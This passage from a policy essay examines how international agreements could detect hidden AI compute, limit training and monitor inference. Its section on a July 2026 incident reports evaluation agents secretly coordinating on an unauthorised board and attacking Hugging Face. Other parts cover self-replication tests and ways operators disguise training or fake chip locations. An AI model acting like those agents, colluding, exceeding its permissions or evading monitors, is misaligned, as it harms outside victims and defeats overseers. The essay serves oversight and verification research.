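| 10,000 | 10 megawatts (MW) | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant, odd on so small a building | Good |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled units like those at hospitals and hotels | Poor |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Close to none |

The 10 MW boundary comes from a single study by Joshua Clymer, who tested a program that picks out data centres in satellite images. The program found every facility above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may well do better with sharper images and more staff. If they don't, the clusters they miss could still be powerful. A cluster of 10,000 H100s is about the smallest that satellites find reliably. Running at 40 per cent of top speed, it would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations in a year, slightly more than the upper estimate for training a frontier model of 2025. One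 draft agreement that Koopmanschap and Barten review would monitor clusters of as few as sixteen H100s, about one six-hundredth of that size.

Images of large sites can also show whether the buildings are in use. Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* describes a 133 MW site with 151,000 H100-equivalents, where moving cooling fans and cars parked at the entrances were strong evidence that two buildings were operating. Epoch AI's *Methodology* notes that some cooling systems are hard to see from outside the building, though this is rare for modern AI data centres. The owner and user may also remain unclear. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch also warns that many data centres below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of AI compute.

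Computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so infrared cameras are another way to look for them. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* describes a satellite image, with a resolution of 3.5 metres, that shows where heat escapes from a 700 MW site. That site uses seventy times as much power as a cluster of 10,000 H100s, so the image is weak evidence that satellites could detect smaller sites. Heat alone also can't distinguish AI from other computing, such as the cryptocurrency mining at this site. Drones and aircraft take much sharper pictures than satellites, but a state can close its airspace to them.

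Electricity records have a similar weakness. An AI cluster tends to draw steady power day and night, while most commercial buildings use less at night. An electricity company would notice a 10 MW load, but the load might belong to a paper mill, a chemical plant or one of the 137 cryptocurrency mines that American officials have identified. Worldwide, an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres use more than 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 use more than 0.1 MW. The method also needs the electricity company's cooperation, which a government running its own secret project would not allow.

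Small clusters therefore leave inspectors with too many suspect sites. Suppose 10,000 data centres are big enough to hold 1,000 H100s, and five of them contain a hidden AI cluster. A remote test that catches four out of five and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest would flag four real clusters and about 200 innocent sites. Applying a second test with the same error rates to those sites would leave about three real clusters and four false alarms, if the two tests' errors are independent. Satellite images and power records don't quite meet that condition, because a small cluster is hard to spot in both. A tip from an employee would be a more useful second test.

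All these estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think 100,000 H100-equivalents would be hard to hide, but say that even at that size, determined concealment could not be ruled out with full confidence.

### Networks, inspectors and informants

Network traffic is most useful for finding projects that spread one training run over several sites, because the sites have to exchange large amounts of data. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for suspicious traffic patterns, but thinks competent adversaries might defeat these checks. Koopmanschap and Barten don't estimate the smallest project this method could find. A single cluster doing research with a downloaded model needs hardly any outside traffic, so network monitoring would probably miss it.

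Inspectors can count any number of chips inside a building, but they first have to know which building to enter. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests combining visits to suspect sites with public information such as news reports and social media posts about construction. According to the paper, inspectors would probably have trouble with data centres that are underwater, or otherwise well hidden and run with strict secrecy.

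People who know about a project can reveal it, whatever its size, and explain what it is for. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, and both have strong precedents. One precedent is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme for reporting securities violations, set up under a 2010 law. How much to trust an informant depends on the evidence he brings. Inspectors can check a photograph of the servers or an invoice, but a rumour may come from a rival or a disgruntled employee.

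Research-capable AI weakens this method. If agents do most of the research on a cluster of 1,000 chips, the project might need only a few technicians and whoever funds it, leaving very few people who could reveal it.

*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that human sources will become more important because AI will make technical surveillance cheap and fill the information environment with noise and disinformation. Governments can start some of this intelligence work without a treaty. IFP recommends that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute abroad without the host country's cooperation.

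### Who might be hiding

The chance of detection depends on the actor as well as the size of the cluster. The chip numbers in this table are rough guesses at how many chips each actor could plausibly hide from the authorities, and the ranges overlap.

| Actor | Hidden chips (H100-equivalents) | What might reveal it | What can reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major state | 100,000 to 1 million | Gaps in production records, power use, defectors | Negotiation, mutual inspection, foreign intelligence |
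| Small state | 1,000 to 100,000 | Import records, its few large sites | Control of chip supplies, trade and diplomatic pressure |
| Company | 100 to 100,000 | Employees, invoices, building permits | Licences, courts, rewards for whistleblowers |
| Criminal group | 10 to 1,000 | Payments, thefts, odd cloud accounts | Police, banks, cloud companies |
| Individual | Up to about 10 | Very little, unless he talks | Cloud companies' identity checks, ordinary policing |
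| AI system running without its developer's permission | Whatever it can rent or break into | Victims, bills, computer logs | Cloud companies, owners of the machines, network operators |

A major state has the most chips and is also the hardest to investigate, since it controls the police, the building permits and often the electricity company. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of its latest scenario similarly argues that the American and Chinese governments could probably build covert projects with more compute and knowledge than outsiders. An individual is nearly invisible but probably can't get far with ten chips. Companies and small states with a few thousand chips are the most awkward for enforcement, because they might make real progress if research turns out to need little compute, and satellites might not find their chips.

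### Location checks and the law

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than hunt for secret data centres. They argue that the supply chain is narrow, while covert sites may be hard to detect and distributed training could let many small sites train a model together. Inspectors could immediately visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. A less intrusive approach is location verification, in which each chip reports roughly where it is.

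The chip holds a private key, a secret number with which it can sign messages. A server at a known place sends it a random number. The chip signs the number and sends it back, and the server measures how long this takes. No signal travels faster than light, so the reply time limits how far away the chip can be:

distance ≤ speed of light × reply time ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets a valid signed reply from a chip within 4 milliseconds of sending a request, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away, so it can't be in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away. The true distance is usually well below the limit, because signals travel about a third slower through optical fibre than light does in a vacuum, and the chip needs time to sign. Several servers in different places can narrow the area.

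A slow reply proves much less, because the chip may be far away or the network may be busy. If no reply comes, someone may have smuggled the chip, or it may just be switched off or broken. Barnett therefore wants the check to be always on, so that a chip has to confirm its location to work. Otherwise the owner of a missing chip could ignore the request.

Even a fast reply proves only that something holding the key is nearby. Scher and Thiergart consider protecting the key the main security problem, because anyone who extracted it could fake the chip's location. A genuine reply also doesn't identify the person using the chip, who may be renting it from another country, or show what the chip is computing. That requires separate monitoring of declared chips. The method needs new chips or an extra processor beside old ones, so it can't locate unmodified chips that have already disappeared.

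In the United States, the Chip Security Act would require location verification for export-controlled advanced chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and its supporters were still urging Congress to pass it in 2026. Export licences control whom a company may sell to, but once the chips have left, officials rely largely on paperwork and occasional visits to track them. IFP recommends closing gaps in the chip controls and ensuring that the Commerce Department bureau that runs them can track sales of American chips. Chinese firms can also lawfully use some advanced American chips through cloud services, which a location check would not detect because the chips remain where they are allowed to be.

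### Half a million hidden chips in Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the AI Futures Project released in July 2026, gives the most detailed public estimate of what a state could hide. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes it as a proposal to delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, until 2040. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development and check each other's compliance. In one branch, a covert Chinese project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, or 0.25 per cent of the world's roughly 200 million.

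*Introducing Plan A* argues that few chips would escape because most are in giant data centres that are hard to hide, and investigators could trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The scenario's team estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The remaining 1.5 per cent would be three million chips out of 200 million, spread among many owners. One team member's median estimate is that a competent Chinese covert project could divert roughly 0.5 per cent of world compute. On the same total, that would be a million chips, twice the number in the branch.

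These percentages are estimates, and small changes in them matter. Half a million H100s would draw about 500 MW at today's efficiency, fifty times the level at which satellites can reliably detect a project, though chips in 2029 will probably need less power for the same work. The team thinks a project of that size would very likely be discovered eventually, but is less sure of this than of its other conclusions. The branch describes what happens if the authorities don't notice the chips being diverted and then can't detect the project.

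In the scenario, the project makes slow progress even when it goes undetected. In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a defender of the plan argues that a secret project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute the leading laboratories had before the deal. It would also struggle to use the best legal models for its research, because their hosts monitor customers' use. Readers of the branch asked why the project needs more than ten years for work that an open race would finish in about one. The team replied that compute is a key driver of progress.

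Whether that is enough depends on the exponent *e* that links the pace of research to compute. To match one year of the leader's progress, a project with a thirtieth of the leader's compute needs 30 years if *e* is 1, about five and a half if *e* is 0.5, and a little over two if *e* is 0.25. It needs ten years or more only if *e* is at least 0.68. That is possible, but at 0.5 the project would succeed in the mid-2030s. Plan A also has companies publish their research methods, which a covert project could read. The plan limits this risk by slowing algorithmic progress and letting legal AI improve mostly through more compute.

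However, more compute makes verification harder. To rule out a hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, inspectors can lose track of no more than 0.5 per cent of a stock of 20 million, or 0.05 per cent of a stock of 200 million. But the same hidden cluster is less of a threat if legal developers can use their larger stock to stay ahead, which a complete halt would forbid. One member of the team estimates a risk of around 20 per cent that a covert project overtakes the signatories or comes close enough to force them to act.

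### What the Hugging Face attack revealed

Agents that misbehave inside a known data centre should be much easier to detect than a secret cluster, because the developer owns the machines and keeps the logs. An incident in July 2026 tested this. During an evaluation of hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts many of the world's open models.

The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't conclude that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, nine days after the attack began, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR investigated and reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them had joined the attack.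 METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's scoring program worked.

OpenAI had skilled staff and direct access to the machines, yet the victim raised the alarm publicly before the company had traced the attack to its own agents. The volume of activity evidently didn't lead to an early discovery. If the agents had been quietly improving an AI model instead, there would have been no outside victim to report it. But OpenAI identified the source within about a week, and investigators could later use records to reconstruct much of what the agents had done. The developer would not have had those records if the agents had been running on a downloaded model on a stranger's computers.

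In the interview with Kokotajlo that Rodriguez and Cox published, Rodriguez asks why developers can't fix problems like the Hugging Face incident as they arise. Kokotajlo replies that some failures may stay hidden until it is too late, because a capable agent with the wrong goals might realise that it has them and conceal them. The July incident doesn't establish that OpenAI's agents were concealing their goals. But if a monitoring system misses agents that break the rules fairly openly, it gives little assurance that it would catch agents that try to hide.

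### Tests of self-replication

An AI system that escapes from its developer can last only if it finds computers to run on. Researchers call the skills it needs autonomous replication and adaptation: obtaining computing power, copying its own weights to new machines, and coping with obstacles such as shutdown attempts. Barnett points out that a system with these skills could spread widely without being able to do large-scale harm. It would become much more dangerous if it could also do AI research.

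The UK's AI Security Institute split these skills into 20 families of tasks in *RepliBench* (2025). The best model it tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, had a better than even chance of at least one success in ten attempts on 15 families. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it reached that level in nine families. The models could rent cloud servers and copy weights out of weakly protected systems, but they had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would keep running reliably. The institute concluded that they did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

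That conclusion is more than a year old, and current models are far more capable, so the results are better read as a minimum. But the tests may also overstate what a model could do in practice. A model that succeeds once in ten attempts in an exercise may be detected in the real world because of the nine failures. Passing each part separately also doesn't show that a model can do everything in sequence, pay for its servers every month and keep running while people are looking for it.

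An escaped model's size affects who could find it. A model with a terabyte of weights can run only on large servers, so their owners and cloud companies would be best placed to notice it, through unpaid bills or machines that are busy for no known reason. A smaller model that fits on a gaming card could run on millions of computers, most of them in homes where nobody checks what the computer is doing.

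## Limits on training and how long they hold

Authorities can't watch every home computer, so most plans for restraining AI focus on keeping dangerous models from being trained in the first place. Training is easier to detect because a frontier model takes thousands of chips and several months to train. A training limit works as long as dangerous models need more compute than it allows and authorities can detect the runs that exceed it. Better training methods and models that can do research make both conditions less likely to hold.

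### A draft treaty

The most detailed plan for such a limit comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which includes draft treaty articles. One of them, Barnett, later built *The Closing Window* around the same design. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states that applied these rules:

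| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Free, with no approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed only with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The ceiling is deliberately lower than the amount of compute used to train frontier models. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Many of these have public weights. The treaty could not stop people from using them, so it has a separate limit on how much anyone may retrain them.

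A developer who wanted to train in the monitored range would submit the code, the data and an estimate of the total operations. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and it could use only methods on an approved list. A technical body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities, and could exempt safe uses such as medical technology or self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues compare the ceiling to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

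Every cluster with more computing power or memory than sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility within 120 days. Owners could keep their chips, although those with small clusters might have to move them to a larger data centre and use them remotely. The cluster size matches the training limits because sixteen H100s, running at half their top speed in a number format twice as fast as the usual one, need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. But they need only 73 days to reach 10²³, the limit for retraining an existing model, so the rule protects less against someone who starts from downloaded weights.

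Inspectors would track new chips from the factory until they were installed in a declared facility, and production would stop wherever inspectors couldn't do this. Usually, coalition members could buy chips and outsiders could not. The coalition's council could also cap yearly production so that no country could stockpile chips and then leave the coalition. The council, initially just the United States and China, would approve challenge inspections, which are visits to suspected undeclared sites. It would act only by consensus, which appears to let either country block a visit to its own territory. Each would keep its own intelligence services as a check.

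Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would give up some benefits of AI, end the American lead and risk leaking secrets to inspectors. They also acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist. The plan leaves existing chips in use to let people keep using today's models, so a state that left the treaty could resume training quickly. If the coalition instead dismantled the chips and the factories, rebuilding might take a decade or more.

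### Telling training from inference

Inspectors at a declared data centre have to confirm that it only runs models and doesn't train them. Training and inference look different from outside. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange weight updates, which causes heavy traffic between them and a regular rise and fall in power use. Inference needs much less communication with the outside world, because its main output is text.

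Scher and Thiergart describe one approach, compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of every job, and inspectors rerun a sample to check the entries. They add up the hours to see whether enough remain unexplained for a forbidden run. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs about 280,000 chip-hours, so inspectors have to account for more than 96 per cent of the hours to rule out such a run. For 100,000 chips the figure is 99.6 per cent. The operator could also spread the run over a year and use only a twelfth as many hours each month. The reruns need computers that both sides trust not to leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call a tall order.

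Inspectors could learn something about what a chip is doing by measuring its power draw, without seeing the operator's code. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo (2026) recorded 930 five-second traces of the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 chip. A classifier used these traces to distinguish training from inference and from non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, on models it had not seen before. That is a strong result for one chip, but a day contains 17,280 five-second periods, so a 3 per cent error rate would mean about 500 wrong answers a day. Combining many traces would remove random errors, but not errors that a particular program causes every time. Gargiulo also recorded 680 traces of training disguised as inference, and describes these as a first look at evasion rather than a full test.

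*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) presents a method that uses physical readings chips already report, so it needs no extra sensors and doesn't slow the chips down. The paper's 93 training programs include 59 disguised as inference or non-AI work. Inspectors would still have to be sure that the operator hadn't falsified the readings.

An operator can also make harmless work look like training. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes five such loads, including inference requests that arrive at regular intervals and a decoy that goes through the steps of training and discards the result. Three detection rules classified all five as training in at least 97 per cent of traces. An operator could therefore run so many decoys that inspectors learned nothing from an alarm. A treaty might require operators to explain every load that looks like training,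 but inspectors would need access to the code to check the explanations. Two of the rules also missed about half the traces of asynchronous training, in which the chips don't wait for one another.

Scher and Thiergart consider limits on data connections especially promising, because inspectors would not have to recognise any particular job. They suggest groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and a very slow link to everything else. The slow link could still carry text, since even 20,000 tokens a second come to less than a megabit. But a single exchange of weight changes for a 100-billion-parameter model is about 200 gigabytes, which would take almost two days at ten megabits a second. However, one group of 128 H100s could perform 10²⁴ FLOP by itself in about three months, so inspectors would have to use smaller groups or check what happened inside each group.

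The methods differ in how ready they are:

| Method | What it can establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | How many chips are present, and whether they are switched on | Usable now |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Whether staff know of a forbidden run | Usable with little preparation, but reliability unknown |
| Limits on data connections | That separate groups of chips can't efficiently train one model together | Minor changes to existing technology |
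| Power meters and other sensors | Whether the chips' activity matches the declared jobs | Early experiments |
| Devices that read traffic between chips | Whether the chips ran only the declared jobs | Need design and testing |
| Security features built into chips | What each chip computed | Basic versions common, but not secure against a determined state |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* concludes that the methods based on chips and sensors will probably remain open to evasion until much more research is done. Scher and Thiergart think one kind of tamper-resistant monitoring processor could be ready in less than two years and then fitted to existing chips. Until such devices exist, more intrusive physical access can often replace them, which makes verification possible sooner but harder for governments to accept.

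*Verifying International Agreements on AI* deals with the use of thousands of chips for several months, but the draft treaty would monitor even clusters of just over sixteen chips. Even if every method in the table worked at a large data centre, inspectors would need much cheaper versions for thousands of small sites.

### When running a model becomes the danger

Inspectors looking for training would not stop research agents, because the agents work mostly through inference. Both the draft treaty and Barnett's regime permit inference on existing models. Scher and colleagues write that once a model could substantially automate AI development, more efficient algorithms could make up for the limits on hardware, which is a reason to stop before anyone trains such a model.

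If an AI that speeds AI research already exists, Barnett sees two ways to control its use. Authorities can look for forbidden work, such as AI research, or check that chips run only approved models.

Restricting the use of AI for AI research requires inspectors to understand what the model is being asked to do. Training and inference use chips differently, but an agent debugging a training program may use them in the same way as one debugging a payroll program. Someone, or some trusted software, therefore has to read the requests and answers. Companies that host models already do this to some extent. Under an international agreement, a rival state would also need assurance that the checks were honest, and the material being read would include medical questions, business plans and government work.

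Authorities could read fewer requests if they allowed only approved models. To check that an approved model was used, inspectors could record a sample of requests, rerun them on that model and compare the answers. But chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the order of their calculations, so even the same model may give a different answer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* covers ways to control this variation. A larger difficulty is that the approved model may be capable of AI research, in which case authorities would still have to read the requests.

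Inference can also run on far smaller clusters. The earlier estimate for a top open model is that sixteen H100s can run one copy and about 50 agents, and the draft treaty would not monitor a cluster of exactly that size. Authorities could lower the threshold to eight chips, but people could then compress the model to fit. A limit designed to catch training runs therefore misses many of the clusters that could run a research-capable model.

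Scher and Thiergart expect inference to be difficult to monitor because authorities have to know about all of it. They suggest keeping a model's weights in a secure, closely watched data centre, which is possible only if the weights have never left. They also propose building models that refuse to help anyone break an international agreement. They think this is probably feasible for models like those available in 2024, after a few years of work, but perhaps extremely difficult for more capable ones. Anyone with a copy of the weights could try to train the model to stop refusing.

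The draft treaty requires the operator to switch the chips off if inspectors can't get enough assurance by any method. Today that would be a last resort for a few suspicious sites. If research-capable models were widely available, authorities might have to order shutdowns much more often, and people would lose the ordinary AI services that the treaty is meant to preserve.

### Calculating how long a limit lasts

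Suppose a dangerous model needs *D* FLOP to train with today's methods, and the law sets the limit at *L*. Algorithmic progress cuts the amount needed *r*-fold every year, so after *t* years it is *D*/*r*ᵗ. The limit stops working after *T* years, when this amount has fallen to *L*:

*D*/*r*^*T* = *L*, and therefore *T* = ln(*D*/*L*) / ln(*r*)

Nobody knows the value of *D*, so the table uses a hypothetical 10²⁷ FLOP. The limit of 10²⁴ FLOP comes from the draft treaty. The last column shows how long it would be before people could train the same model with less than 10²² FLOP, which would not be monitored.

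| Yearly fall in compute needed (*r*) | Years until 10²⁴ is enough | The same, if AI triples the pace of research | Years until 10²² is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 10.0 | 3.3 | 16.6 |
| 3-fold | 6.3 | 2.1 | 10.5 |
| 6-fold | 3.9 | 1.3 | 6.4 |
| 60-fold | 1.7 | 0.6 | 2.8 |

If research goes three times as fast, each calendar year brings three years of progress, so the yearly fall is *r*³ instead of *r*, and each time in the table drops to a third. A widely available model that can do research could therefore shorten the time a limit holds, even if nobody broke the limit.

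Setting the limit ten times lower makes it last 2.1 years longer at *r* = 3, but only about seven months longer at *r* = 60. It also bans more harmless models. An error in *D* has the same effect as a change in the limit, so if the dangerous model actually needs 10²⁶ FLOP, the limit lasts 4.2 years at *r* = 3 instead of 6.3.

Authorities can lower the limit as methods improve. Under the draft treaty, the head of the technical body could do so immediately for thirty days if waiting posed a security risk, and the council would then have to approve the change. At *r* = 3, the ceiling would have to fall from 10²⁴ to about 4 × 10²¹ within five years, which is below the level at which monitoring now begins. Scher and colleagues point out that a threefold yearly gain would also require monitoring clusters a third as large each year to keep the same assurance. Starting from sixteen H100s, authorities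 would have to monitor single chips after two and a half years, and eventually home computers. The treaty would therefore also restrict research on better methods, to try to reduce *r*.

### Where the estimates of progress come from

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, who compared hundreds of language models. They estimated the 22,000-fold gain over eleven years that Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for, an average of 2.5-fold a year. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of roughly twofold to sixfold a year, also from a 2024 study.

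A known weakness of this kind of estimate is that developers improved their methods and added compute in the same years, so the two effects are hard to separate. Gundlach and colleagues cite a critique by Whitfill, who thinks a correction could reduce the estimated progress about tenfold. Spread over eleven years, that lowers the yearly figure only from 2.5 to 2.0. In the example above, the limit would then last about ten years instead of seven and a half.

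More recent estimates use benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a common scale. Its statistical model predicts a score from the difference between an AI model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty, so it can compare AI models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Researchers can then estimate how much less compute a newer model needed to reach an older one's level. Ho and colleagues found faster progress than earlier work had, but their results were broadly consistent with it. Barnett's much wider range, from threefold to sixtyfold, draws on three publications from 2024 to 2026.

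The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The 22,000-fold figure covers initial training, while benchmark scores also reflect post-training and better data, which can greatly improve a model with little compute. Distillation, which trains a small model on a large one's answers, also looks very efficient if the count leaves out the compute used to train the large model. That gain still matters for a training limit, because a hidden group can download the large model and needs to perform only the small run.

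Estimates of progress also depend on the starting point, and Gundlach and colleagues show that progress can look exponential against one older algorithm and be zero against another. Combining separately measured gains is also misleading. In their experiments, a set of changes together made training 7.9 times as efficient as the old design, while multiplying the individual gains would have predicted 21.7 times.

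Some methods become more valuable with scale, so part of the measured progress in efficiency may also come from growing compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for notable models grew about fourfold a year. A ban on larger runs would end that growth, so efficiency might improve more slowly during a halt than before. An estimate based on the past rate would then be too short for how long a limit lasts, unless researchers confined to small runs found more methods that work well at that scale.

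### What the formula leaves out

Actual progress is uneven, although a constant *r* suggests a steady decline that authorities could watch and respond to. The transformer alone cut the compute needed about 7.2-fold, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. That is nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate. A similar discovery during a halt would take that time off the limit at once, and perhaps only the group that made it would know.

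The formula also assumes that only training makes a model dangerous. People can get better results from a finished model by running it longer on each problem, and that compute doesn't count towards a training limit. Barnett thinks this may matter less than it seems, because doing it at a dangerous scale might require large clusters that authorities already watch. A group can also start from an existing model, and the compute used to make that model won't count towards the group's total.

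Other omissions make the formula too pessimistic. Even once 10²⁴ FLOP is enough to train the model, not every group with that much compute will be able to build it. A group also needs to know the method, collect the data and get a complicated training run to work. The best methods may stay secret inside a few companies. AI that can do research weakens this protection, since it could supply part of the missing skill.

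Pilz, Heim and Brown also argue that greater efficiency helps leaders as well as followers. A method that lets a small group train last year's model also lets a large developer train a better one, so the large developer usually encounters new dangers first. A training limit removes much of this early warning because it bars large developers from using new methods at full scale. This is an argument for holding down *r* as well as limiting compute during a halt.

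### Training across many small clusters

The cluster rule is based on the assumption that small clusters can do only small amounts of training. A hundred clusters of sixteen H100s each would cost about $50 million at 2025 prices. If they could work as one machine without losing speed, they would perform 10²⁴ FLOP in a week and 10²⁵ in 73 days.

Distance used to make this impractical, because chips in ordinary training exchange updates at every step. In a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their results. For a model with 50 billion parameters, one exchange is about 100 gigabytes, which takes 13 minutes at a gigabit a second. If a step takes 30 seconds, exchanging after every step would leave the chips idle most of the time, while exchanging after every 500 steps would add only about 5 per cent to the training time.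 Barnett cites two 2026 papers on DiLoCo, one of which reports that the method scales reliably to larger models.

The draft treaty covers training split across many small sites. It counts chips as one cluster if they are networked to do a job together, wherever they are, or if their machines are linked at more than 25 gigabits a second. A hundred cooperating sites would therefore break the rule, but they would be hard to find because each would look like a small legal cluster.

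Memory is a second barrier. In DiLoCo each site holds the entire model, and a common training method needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes, enough for at most 80 billion parameters. To train a larger model, the group would have to split it between sites, which requires far more traffic, or use methods that need less memory. The treaty therefore limits the memory of unmonitored clusters as well as their speed, and Barnett suggests such a cap as a first response if distributed training improves. If the cap failed, authorities could lower the permitted cluster size, but they would then have to monitor many more people.

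Spreading training across many sites also has drawbacks for the cheat, who needs a room, a power supply and someone to fix broken machines at each one. If each of a hundred sites had a 2 per cent chance of discovery in a year, independently of the others, authorities would have an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one. That site's network connections could then expose the rest. Distributed training is therefore more useful to a state that can protect its sites from inspectors than to a private group. Scher and Thiergart, who are mainly concerned with states, warn that sites with about 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run. Monitoring only the very largest data centres would miss these sites.

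### Gan's agreement clock

A treaty also has to leave its members enough time to respond when one of them cheats. Gan calculates how long two rival countries, the leader and follower from the catch-up model described earlier, would keep to a pause voluntarily. In this calculation, both countries stop improving their AI, but their compute keeps doubling every six months.

If the follower secretly resumes work, the leader has to discover this and restart before the follower catches up. Gan counts this response window from the start of the secret work, so it includes the time needed for discovery. The window is 12 months if the secret work starts when the pause begins, 8.6 months if it starts a year later and 5.7 months if it starts two years later. It shrinks because the follower has more chips as the pause goes on and can close the gap faster, even though the follower is no closer to the leader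 in capability when the secret work starts.

Gan gives each outcome a value for a country:

- 3.2 if it advances and the other does not respond;
- 2.5 if both pause;
- 1.0 if both race;
- 0.6 if it waits while the other advances.

Without monitoring, each country would do better by advancing, whatever the other did. With monitoring, a country that advances has a chance *p* of being discovered within the window, after which its rival restarts and both race. Complying yields 2.5, while advancing yields an average of 1.0 × *p* + 3.2 × (1 − *p*), so a country does at least as well by complying if *p* is at least 32 per cent.

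As the window shrinks, keeping the same chance of discovering cheating requires more monitoring each month. Neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from the pause on Gan's scale. At the assumed price, that buys enough monitoring to deter cheating only while the window is at least 6.9 months long. The window shrinks to that length at month 18.9, after which at least one country would rather race than pay for the monitoring.

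| Assumption changed | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never supportable |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never supportable |

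The inputs are illustrative, like those of the catch-up model, so these dates are not forecasts. Gan writes that the values placed on survival and on strategic control are not based on evidence. If the risk of catastrophe is much higher, as in the AI Futures Project's scenario, cooperation is supportable only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. "Supportable" means only that cooperation is one possible outcome, and both countries might still race because each expects the other to.

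The standard of success is also low. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated would still get away with it 68 per cent of the time. The risk of being caught may deter a government that weighs gains against losses as Gan assumes, but it would not satisfy anyone who thinks a single successful violation could be fatal. In Gan's example, a follower that overtakes the paused leader doesn't reach the final level of capability first, because the leader restarts and passes it again, so the follower's time ahead matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself.

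The prediction that the window will shrink is more convincing than the predicted dates. If chips accumulate during a pause, anyone who cheats can move faster later in the pause than at the start. Plan A envisages a five-year pause, so its members would need monitoring that became cheaper or better over time. They could also slow the accumulation of chips, which the draft treaty's cap on chip production would do directly. In Gan's model, the window would stop shrinking if compute stopped growing. Gan assumes that neither country improves its methods during the pause. If research-capable models kept improving methods despite the ban, the window would close faster than Gan calculates.

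### Whether compute is the right thing to limit

Critics of compute thresholds object that the number of operations is a poor measure of danger. A large model for weather forecasting may be harmless, while a small one trained on the right data may be very good at AI research. A fixed threshold will therefore ban some safe models and permit some dangerous ones, and it will permit more dangerous ones as methods improve.

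Scher and colleagues accept much of this. They would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Testing afterwards is too late if the developer can't prove that it has deleted the weights. Compute can be estimated in advance, and inspectors can compare the estimate with the chips and hours actually used. Scher and colleagues chose a low ceiling because they think setting it too high is much worse than setting it too low. That judgement follows from their view of extinction risk, and someone who thinks the risk is small would reasonably give more weight to the lost benefits.

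Critics can also object that developers may be able to evade the rule through how they count operations. The draft treaty has to specify which number format to use, and it includes post-training and large automated searches that adjust the weights, so that developers can't exclude this work by renaming it. Developers might also exploit exemptions for medicine or driving by describing a general model as a specialised one. More generally, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that proving a run stayed below some number of operations doesn't prove that the rule achieved its purpose. Someone still has to show that models below that number are safe.

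A limit on training compute can be useful for a few years even if it is a poor measure of danger. Today's frontier models take far more compute than any small group can hide, so a ceiling would stop the largest known projects and leave most other users of AI alone. But nobody knows when it will stop working. Scher and colleagues would have inspectors test models trained in the monitored range and watch for signs that small runs are producing more capable systems. Testing would give some warning of ordinary progress, but only for methods on the approved list, because a hidden group that found a better method would not submit its model.

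## Controls on weights, model releases and research

A hidden group that evades a training limit makes much more progress if it has a strong model to start from and good methods to copy. It will usually get both, directly or indirectly, from the leading developers. Authorities can try to make weights harder to steal, decide which models a developer may publish, and restrict research into better methods.

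### Security levels for weights

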